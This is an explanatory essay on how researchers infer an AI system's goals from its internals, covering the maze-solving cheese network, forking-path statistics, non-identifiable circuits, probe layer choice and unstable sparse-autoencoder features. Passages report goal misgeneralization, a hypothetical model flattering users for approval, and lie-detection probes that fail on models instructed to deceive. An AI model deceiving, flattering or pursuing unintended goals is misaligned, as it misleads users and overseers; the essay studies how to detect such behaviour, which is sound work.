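# Interpreter degrees of freedom in reading goals from model internals

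## How a claim about a model's goal is read from its internals

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and what those quantities do. One hope is that people could use it to find out what goals an AI system has. A researcher looks inside the network, finds something that seems to represent an outcome, and concludes that the system pursues that outcome. To get there, she makes several choices that each had more than one defensible option, and a colleague who chose differently might have found another goal. This latitude is called interpreter degrees of freedom, or analytic freedom for short.

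The older way to judge a system's goals is to watch its behaviour, which can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) gives two reasons. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with unwanted goals may behave well in a test because good behaviour happens to serve them. Examining the agent's internals might avoid both problems, but the paper adds that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. Research groups follow a rough sequence of steps, but they carry it out differently.

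### The steps

A neural network turns an input into an output in successive stages called layers. For each input, every unit in a layer computes a number called its activation. A researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations. There are usually too many to study at once, so she chooses which layer to examine.

Raw activations are numbers that mean little to a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect them to concepts a person can name. In one, the researcher starts with a concept, such as "where the target is", and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations carry information about the concept.

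On the other route, the researcher starts from the activations and looks for the parts that make them up. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild each set of activations by combining a few directions from a long list. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units that can be present more or less strongly. The list is called a dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature, a candidate for a single concept. To label a feature, the researcher, or a language model working for her, collects the inputs on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, since labels can be unreliable.

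Validation usually means changing a model's activations and comparing its behaviour before and after, using some success metric. In an ablation, the researcher removes a part's contribution by replacing its activations with another value, such as zero, an average, or what the part computed on a different input. This replacement value is the ablation baseline. She can also set an activation to a value of her choosing or add a whole pattern to a layer. If she finds that several components together produce the behaviour, she has found a circuit. The final claim, "this model is after G", is an inference from all the earlier steps rather than a direct measurement.

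### The maze network

The best-known worked example is a small network that steers a mouse through a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to study agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea of the task to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger and contains a newer implementation of it.

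The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze. The network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the maze and at each step moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it where it is. Reaching a piece of cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such networks, which differed in where the cheese could be during training. For network *n*, it lay on a random free tile among the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Each network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fifteen convolutional layers, and was trained on 100,000 different mazes over 200 million steps.

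Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, chose the network with *n* = 5 and tested it with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, having written down their predictions beforehand. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes walked past the turning and on towards the top right. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Over 5,239 runs in such mazes, all with the cheese outside its training region, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

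So what is the network after? There are at least three candidates.

- It seeks cheese. On this reading the other 29% of runs are lapses of some kind, although the mouse navigates perfectly competently in them.
- It seeks the corner where the cheese used to be. Then the 71% needs explaining away, and that is a lot of accidental cheese.
- It has both goals, and the context decides which one wins.

Mini and colleagues favour the last reading. To find out which contexts matter, they tested eleven measurements of the maze as predictors of the mouse's choice. Six did better than always guessing "cheese", and three of those kept the same direction of effect across 2,000 random splits of the data: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. A regression on these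 three predicted the choice in 82.4% of mazes, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which cuts the errors by a bit more than a third. The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even with the number of steps held constant, which is odd for an efficient cheese-seeker, since the mouse can't walk through walls. They interpret this to mean that seeing cheese nearby switches on the cheese-seeking.

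The two-goal reading fits the behaviour best, but it is also the most flexible of the three. The claim that context decides which goal the mouse pursues is compatible with any behaviour until somebody specifies the contexts, and specifying them with three distances still leaves about one choice in six unexplained. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, so another description may fit better than all three.

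### What a goal claim asserts

A goal claim is a statement that a model pursues some outcome, and it implies what the model would do in situations nobody has observed yet. It is stronger than two other statements that are easily confused with it.

Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show how the network uses it. Suppose a probe recovers the cheese's position from the activations of a network that steers a mouse through a maze. The network could be steering the mouse towards the cheese or away from it, since both require the cheese's position. Showing that the information affects the output is also not enough to identify the goal. If changing the internal record of the cheese's position changes the mouse's route, the network uses that record, but it might be using the cheese as a landmark on the way to the corner.

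Saying that a mouse "seeks cheese" commits the speaker to predictions about its behaviour, for instance that it will take a detour when someone walls off the short route, or that it will still prefer the cheese in a larger maze. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end.

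Langosco and colleagues give a formula that makes the difficulty exact. Write τ for an observed run of behaviour and R for a candidate objective. Then

P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · P(R)

The probability of an objective R after seeing behaviour τ is proportional to p(τ | R), the probability of that behaviour under the objective, times how plausible the objective was beforehand. If two objectives make every observed run equally probable, p(τ | R) cancels and the observations leave the odds between them unchanged. In the strictest version of the maze task, where the cheese is always in the same top-right spot, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are such a pair, so no amount of training footage can separate them. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5×5 corner region, the two are not perfectly tied, since a mouse that merely went to the region would often miss the cheese. Tests in new mazes can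 distinguish the objectives. Evidence from inside the network might do so before the system meets a new situation, which is the main reason to want such evidence.

Langosco and colleagues also ask whether it is warranted to describe an agent as having a goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the behaviour in the new environment to be more probable, on average, under a mixture of goal-pursuing agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They also acknowledge that it can be hard to identify the goal. In another of their games, an agent trained to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a level ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" fitted the behaviour they first saw, so they ran further experiments to tell the two apart.

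### Five choices inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues expected to find circuits for both goals in the network, because its behaviour had suggested both, but they report circuits for only one, the cheese.

They had to pick a layer and chose one about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly overlays the maze. A layer nearer the image would presumably hold more information about what the maze looks like, and one nearer the output more about which way to move.

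"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" interprets the network's channels directly, without a probe or sparse autoencoder. The researchers moved the cheese around and judged by eye that eleven of the 128 channels had a patch of positive activation that followed it. They studied channel 55 most, and used a narrower set of seven "effective" channels for some later measurements.

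The paper calls the channels "cheese-tracking", which implies that they carry the cheese's location, but it also describes the search as one for "goal-motivation circuits", which implies that they motivate the mouse. In an experiment that bears on this difference, the researchers took a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it, and subtracted it while the network ran. Across 100 mazes, this sharply lowered the probability that the mouse turned towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did nothing. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting it had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. A mouse that can't see the cheese takes the same path as one that doesn't care about it, so "perception of cheese" fits this result at least as well as "desire for cheese". Perception also fits the lack of effect from adding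 the vector, since a network that already registers the cheese would change little if the signal were added again.

An ablation needs a baseline, and the team used activations from other mazes. They reasoned that if the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change behaviour, while swapping in activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Zeros or averages would also have been defensible, but they would have tested whether the channels matter rather than whether they carry a location.

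The team also overwrote activations with chosen values. Setting just one of 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. They had tuned that value by hand on a single maze. The edit worked less well the further the target lay from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels slightly raised the average per-step probability of following the path to the target, from 0.647 to 0.695 on 13×13 mazes. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the team concluded that the network contains other cheese-seeking machinery that they did not find.

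How well the eleven channels did depends on the success metric. Mini and colleagues counted how often a swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, it did so in 40% of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere and in 11% when it had been in the same place, a ratio of between three and four. In an appendix, they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. On that measure, swaps from randomly chosen mazes changed the probabilities by 1.26% and same-place swaps by 0.88%, a ratio of about 1.4. The same-place swaps also had a larger effect than same-place swaps of eleven randomly chosen other channels (0.60%), which should not happen if the cheese channels carry only location. They call these figures somewhat weaker than they expected and suspect that they had picked channels with large effects in general. The decision square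 is probably the better place to test a claim about goals, because the candidate goals favour different actions there, but a reader who saw only the appendix would think the evidence much weaker.

### Agents read in this way since

Later work has applied the same steps to other agents, mostly to look for plans. The researchers usually knew the goal from the task, so these studies are good evidence about methods but weaker evidence about whether anyone could discover an unknown goal.

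Two of these studies concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. The probes had only 160 parameters and far outperformed control probes that received just the raw board, so they had not worked out the prediction by themselves. The team could make the agent carry out a different plan by altering the decoded one inside the network.

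Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a network of the same design by hand instead of using probes. They labelled 59 as carrying planned paths and could not interpret 21. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Their comparison of channels with probes shows that the unit of analysis can matter a great deal. Attempts to redirect the agent through the channels for its own movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% through a probe for the same concept.

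The most direct sequel to the maze study is a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. Its agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The network used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation, and had no counterpart to the cheese channels. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers showed the same arrangement. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time; with 4.8 added to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. An interpreter who expected one channel per goal, as the cheese result would suggest, would have looked for something that isn't there. The author also cautions that such edits push the network outside its usual range, and so may not work through the mechanism it normally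 uses to select a target.

The largest agent in this line of work is OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which Arghal and colleagues studied as it moved through a grid described in text towards a goal square named in its instructions. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the contents of 11×11 grids with 75.7% accuracy, while a linear probe managed 39.1% on the same activations. Replacing activations at a single layer did not change the model's choices. Replacing them across all layers at once did, but only at certain positions in the text. The evidence that the grid information drives the model's behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a probe can recover it. The model also behaved in a way that the goal of reaching the square would not predict. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Arghal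 and colleagues guess that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

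## Forking paths: how free choices produce findings

A second team studying the maze network could have made different choices and defended them. This freedom caused problems in psychology before it did in interpretability. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, named it "researcher degrees of freedom". The term, like "analytic freedom", refers to the decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and what to control for.

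As an example, they looked at how researchers discarded reaction times that were too fast to be real in roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, some dropped anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others dropped anything faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one she ends up with.

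To show where this can lead, Simmons and colleagues obtained an impossible result from a real experiment. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and according to their dates of birth, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect, and psychologists conventionally count anything below .05 as a finding. The researchers invented no data, but they left out that they had tested 34 people, used a third song, checked the results after about every ten participants, and asked a dozen questions, including the age of the participant's father. The result depended on adjusting for father's age, and without that adjustment p was .33.

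They then simulated such choices on random data with no real effect. Each figure below comes from 15,000 simulated samples, starting from two groups of 20. A researcher with no such choices to make would get a false finding 5% of the time.

| What the researcher may do | Samples with at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
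| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| Choose among outcomes and add observations | 14.4% |
| Choose among outcomes, add observations and control for gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

### One honest analysis is enough

Simmons and colleagues described researchers who try several analyses and report the one that worked. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the many researchers who don't do this have the same problem. They distinguish four procedures. Below, *y* stands for the data, *T* for a test and φ for all the choices that go into the test.

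- *T(y)*: only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
- *T(y; φ)*: several tests are possible, and she fixes φ before she sees the data.
- *T(y; φ(y))*: she runs a single test, but she would have run a different one on different data.
- *T(y; φ_best(y))*: she runs many tests and reports the best. This is fishing.

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers let the data guide them to a single test. When critics point this out, these researchers think they are being accused of fishing. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, as if that meant they had chosen it before seeing the data.

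A single test chosen in this way is a problem because a p-value depends on data that did not occur. It is the probability that the whole procedure, including the choice of test, would produce a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better at a maths problem about health care and Republicans to do better at one about the military. A pattern found only among men would fit her theory, since men may be more ideological, and so would one found only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. She tests whichever pattern she sees. Each step feels like the only sensible one, but she had many other routes to a finding. These forking paths are the analyses she would have run if the data had looked different.

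The same thing can easily happen with a network. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model pursues its users' approval. She looks through the features of a middle layer, finds one that is active on compliments, and sets it to zero. The model then flatters less. She has run only one analysis, and she has run it honestly. But if nothing in the middle layer had looked right, she might have tried a later one, reasoning that goals should show up close to the output. If zeroing the feature had done nothing, she might have decided that an average value was a fairer baseline and used that instead.

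The argument is weak in one respect: it depends on what people would have done, which nobody can observe. Gelman and Loken concede that this can seem unfair. Their best evidence is a pair of similar studies on the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One, on the colour of women's shirts, compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported an effect across all women. The other, on voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported opposite effects in single and married women. Both reported significant results for the comparison they featured, and the shirt team defended its choice of days as standard in the field.

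A doctoral student later asked Gelman whether forking paths were just multiple testing under another name. Gelman (2018) replied in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that the problem was "multiple potential testing", and that choices in preparing the data count as much as choices in analysing them. For an interpreter, data preparation includes choosing which prompts to record and which positions in the text to average over.

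### The arithmetic of 540 analyses

Take an interpreter who could reasonably use any of five layers, four dictionaries, three labelling methods, three ablation baselines and three success metrics. She has 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 540 possible analyses. Suppose the model does not pursue the goal she expects, but each analysis has an independent 5% chance of showing that goal by accident. The chance that at least one of *n* analyses shows it is

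1 − 0.95ⁿ

If analyses are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 51% for 14 analyses and over 99% for 100. Fourteen analyses are less than 3% of the grid, and trying every layer with every metric, with the other choices fixed, takes 15.

Real analyses are not independent, though, because they examine the same network, often on the same inputs. Neighbouring layers can hold much of the same information, and dictionaries trained on the same activations are likely to overlap. If two analyses nearly always agree, running the second adds little to the chance of a false hit. If all 540 always agree, the chance of at least one false hit is 5%. The true figure is between 5% and near certainty, depending on how closely the analyses' results agree.

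The simulations in *False-Positive Psychology* give some idea of how much correlation between tests reduces the chance of a false finding. Three independent tests would produce at least one false finding 14.3% of the time. Three tests on two outcomes correlated at .50 did so 9.5% of the time, about as often as two independent tests would. If every option in the four-freedom simulation can be combined with every other, there are 72 analyses, and the 60.7% rate is what about 18 independent tests would give. Reducing the 540 analyses in the same proportion leaves the equivalent of 135 independent tests, which would still have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one false finding. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion in networks, where the analyses may be much more alike. But the 540 analyses would have to be equivalent to fewer than 14 independent tests before the chance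 fell below half.

Correlation between analyses does not change the average number of accidental hits, which stays at 27 out of 540, but it concentrates them, so most networks yield none and a few yield many. Agreement between analyses is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because 200 analyses that point to the same goal may all share the same mistake.

### Two warnings from brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem on a larger scale. A functional MRI scan measures a signal related to blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers commonly run a separate test on each one. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. With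 a threshold of p < .001 for each voxel, 16 of 8,064 voxels responded significantly to the photographs, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average at that threshold. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 540 analyses would require p < .00009. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues call it too strict for most brain scans, because neighbouring voxels are highly correlated and real effects are then missed. They recommend methods that adapt to the data. Simmons and colleagues reject such corrections for analytic freedom because nobody knows how many options contributed to a given finding, and without an explicit rule for counting them, the correction adds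 another free choice. The salmon team could count its tests because the software had run all of them, but there is no record of the analyses a researcher would have run on other data.

About a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* (67 of 260) did not correct for multiple comparisons, even though every major imaging package offered a way to do so. Bennett and colleagues add that some researchers corrected certain comparisons and not others, depending on the results. Correcting selectively in this way adds another forking path.

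In the other study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain-imaging dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites it for the finding that research groups got different results from the same data and question. This study resembles the interpreter's position more closely than the salmon study does. A team can correct for every voxel it tests and still disagree with another team that prepared the data differently. A reader who saw only one team's paper could not know that the others disagreed.

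### Fishing, noise and non-identifiability

Forking paths are one way to reach a wrong conclusion, and it helps to distinguish them from three others because each can occur without the rest.

Fishing is deliberate, as when a researcher works through a fixed list of 540 analyses and publishes the most impressive one. She has no forking paths in Gelman and Loken's sense, because she would have run the same list on any data. The researcher who zeroed the compliment feature did have forking paths, though she never fished.

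A researcher who fixes one analysis in advance and runs it on 30 random mazes can still be misled by noise if those mazes happen to be unusual. Testing more mazes fixes that problem, but it doesn't remove the researcher's freedom to choose an analysis. Even with results from every possible maze, and so no sampling error, the researcher would still have to decide whether to measure changes at the decision square, where the cheese channels looked important, or over all free squares, where the evidence was much weaker.

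The remaining problem, non-identifiability, is that several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed how severe this can be, using a network small enough for the team to list every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The team tried both of the usual strategies for finding out how the network does this.

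One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In one study, 85 circuits within a network each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The researchers then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

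The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that implements it. Researchers test each mapping by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change to the activations, and checking whether the network's output still agrees with the algorithm's. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the network that passed every such test, with at least one for each algorithm.

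The team listed the candidates exhaustively, rather than fishing for a result or choosing its analysis based on the data, and the field's own criteria could not distinguish between them. When the team repeated the exercise with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the count, but only up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

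These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who believes this should show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The result also bears only indirectly on claims about goals, because all 85 circuits compute XOR and the explanations differ only in how the network does so. Similarly, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are different goals that predict the same behavior when the cheese never moves from the corner.

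*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because neither correcting for multiple tests nor measuring uncertainty more carefully removes it. Testing the network in more varied ways, usually through more targeted interventions, can rule out some explanations. The paper also links the problem to analytic freedom, because when many explanations fit equally well, the dataset, settings and search procedure determine which one a method returns. But analytic freedom can exist without non-identifiability. The shirt-colour study had forking paths even though its question, whether women wear more red on certain days, has a definite answer that a large study with a fixed protocol could find.

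### The argument in premises

Applied to goals, the worry comes down to this:

1. Several analyses of the same network are defensible.
2. They do not all point to the same goal.
3. What the researcher expects influences which analysis she runs, or which she keeps.
4. Her report does not show that influence.
5. So the report is weaker evidence for the goal than it appears to be.

The maze study alone establishes the first premise. The second is a matter of degree, because the freedom to choose among analyses would do little harm if they nearly always agreed. Researchers can measure how often the analyses disagree by calculating a flip rate.

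The third premise has the least direct support. Simmons and colleagues cite a large psychological literature in which people interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and reach conclusions that are both justifiable and convenient. That evidence is about people in general, and Simmons and colleagues were worried about bias towards publishable results. An interpreter might find an unexpected goal more publishable than the one she predicted, which would bias her against her own prediction. But expectations can bias results even without wishful thinking. A researcher who finds the goal she expected will probably write it up, while one who finds something bizarre will probably check her code first. Checking only the surprising results is enough to bias findings towards the expected ones. Researchers don't always find what they expect, though. Mini and colleagues expected to find circuits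 for two goals and reported only one.

Practice varies on the fourth premise. The short version of the Beatles experiment met the reporting standards of its day. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, published the appendix that weakened their case, so the argument applies less strongly to them.

When a researcher was free to choose among analyses, a positive report is weaker evidence for the goal claim, though the claim may still be true. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a single analysis, fixed in advance, shows goal G in 80% of models that pursue it and in 5% of models that don't. A reader who gave G a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to 80% after a positive report. Now suppose the researcher could choose among 14 independent analyses and would have reported any that showed G. Nearly every model that pursues G would produce a positive report, but so would 51% of those that don't.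 The same reader should then go from 20% to only about 33%, even if the report is word for word the same.

Gelman and Loken describe a study by Nosek, Spies and Motyl that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, the researchers repeated it on a large new sample, with every analysis decision made in advance. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate was right, but it found no significant link (p = .59).

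### If nobody tests for significance

Interpretability researchers rarely report p-values, so a critique built on false-positive rates does not fully apply to their work. The 5% in the calculation above is a placeholder, and the percentages Simmons and colleagues found apply to specific tests on specific kinds of data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

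But an interpreter who claims to have found a goal has applied some standard of success, even an informal one. Perhaps the label fitted the inputs that most activated the feature, or the ablation changed the behaviour in the expected direction. A result can meet any such standard by chance, and leaving out a significance test doesn't make this less likely. It leaves the false positive rate unstated, and that rate could be well below or well above 5%, which is one reason to run the same analysis on randomly initialised networks. Gelman and Loken consider a similar defence from psychologists, that a paper should report what its authors found and not only what they expected. They partly sympathise, but reply that researchers must then weigh the finding against how plausible it was beforehand and against all the data, including the comparisons they did not highlight.

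A better version of the objection is that the effects are often large. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error, and interpreters often have all three. They can easily run a network on thousands of inputs. In the Cape Town thesis, an edit to one layer switched the agent's first target almost every time, which chance does not plausibly explain. For results like this, the researcher's freedom is mostly in deciding what the effect means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about as a separate kind of failure. For example, a larger sample would not settle whether subtracting the cheese vector removed the agent's desire for cheese or its perception of it.

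## Choosing where to look: layer and dictionary

In the example of 540 analyses, the interpreter could choose among five layers and four dictionaries. With a real model, she has far more of both to choose from. Researchers have measured how much these two choices matter, but hardly any of their measurements concern goals. The layer studies are about deception, arithmetic, sentiment and grammar, and the dictionary studies are about features in general.

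### A probe at every layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add numbers, the researchers trained a separate probe for each layer. Each probe took in that layer's activations, scored every possible answer and picked the highest-scoring one. After ten passes through a training set, the researchers measured each probe's accuracy on examples it had not seen. Where accuracy came close to 100%, they concluded that the layer held a clear and stable representation.

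This produces a curve of accuracy against depth. Reporting the highest point can overstate accuracy, because the winning layer may owe its place partly to luck. Suppose a model has 62 layers and none of them carries any information about some yes-or-no property. On 200 test examples, each probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 62 would score about 58% on average. As with the 540 analyses, correlation makes the real inflation smaller, and with 2,000 examples the inflation would be under three points.

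With plenty of data, then, luck is a minor problem. A bigger one is that many layers can score almost equally well, so the choice depends on the interpreter's selection rule. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models from Google's Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 1 to 27 billion parameters, to distinguish honest answers from answers the model gave when instructed to lie. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best layer scored at least 0.998 in every model. Kumar then resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty in which layer was best. In the largest model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62.

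When choosing the best layer, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers to avoid probes that merely picked up the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). This precaution is reasonable, but it affects which layer is selected. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best remaining layer was 33 of 34, while the resampling, which covered all layers, put the peak at layer 6. Researchers could therefore cite whichever result matched their expectation about whether deception shows up early or just before the output.

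### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

The usual way to avoid selection bias is to train the probes on one set of examples, choose the layer on a second and report its score on a third. Any luck that raised the layer's score on the second set won't carry over to the third.

If all three sets come from the same dataset, though, they share its peculiarities. Kumar's honest and deceptive answers came from different system prompts, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, so it may not have lied. The probes did just as well on those examples as on the successful lies (0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model). Kumar points out that the probes could be detecting either an intent to deceive or the type of system prompt.

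A different dataset is a harder test. Kumar took probes trained on instructed lies and tested them on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. In the largest model the AUROC fell to 0.147, so the probe usually ranked the honest answer as the more deceptive one. The choice of layer doesn't explain the drop, because across Kumar's transfer tests on the two largest models, using the layer that worked best for the new dataset made the results slightly worse on average.

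The most useful second dataset separates the property from the things that usually accompany it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three such datasets in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it, so a probe that tracks obedience will mislabel both. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and every one failed at least one of the three tests. An interpreter who tested her chosen layer only on more data of the original kind would not have discovered these failures.

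### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An interpreter who doesn't know which goal a model might have can't train a probe for it, so she may start from a dictionary instead. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the calculation as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations from one layer. The first line, the encoder, turns it into f(x), the strength of each feature, and σ is a function that keeps these strengths from going negative and most of them at zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up the features' directions in those strengths to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this quantity small:

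L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as more features are active or as they become stronger. The traditional penalty, L1, is the sum of the feature strengths. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

Neither term measures whether a feature corresponds to anything the network uses. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds activations accurately from a few features will contain the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations, each made by mixing about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data but recovered almost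 none of the directions; one found only 3. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real language models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a hidden goal, since the concepts involved may well be rare in ordinary text.

The interpreter has to choose the dictionary's size, its sparsity (through λ or k), the text on which she records activations, and the random seed, which fixes the autoencoder's starting weights. She might have reasons for the first three choices, but nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so how much dictionaries differ when only the seed changes is a good measure of how arbitrary a dictionary is.

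### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired each feature with one in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

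In Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary was active on stray characters inside longer words. An interpreter who used only the second dictionary would not have known that the first feature existed.

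A year earlier, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier reports of high agreement between seeds came from smaller dictionaries with a different design. They found L1 dictionaries more stable than TopK ones. In their tests, agreement rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew and as more features could be active at once.

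The largest replication so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. They also compared other designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

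| Design | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

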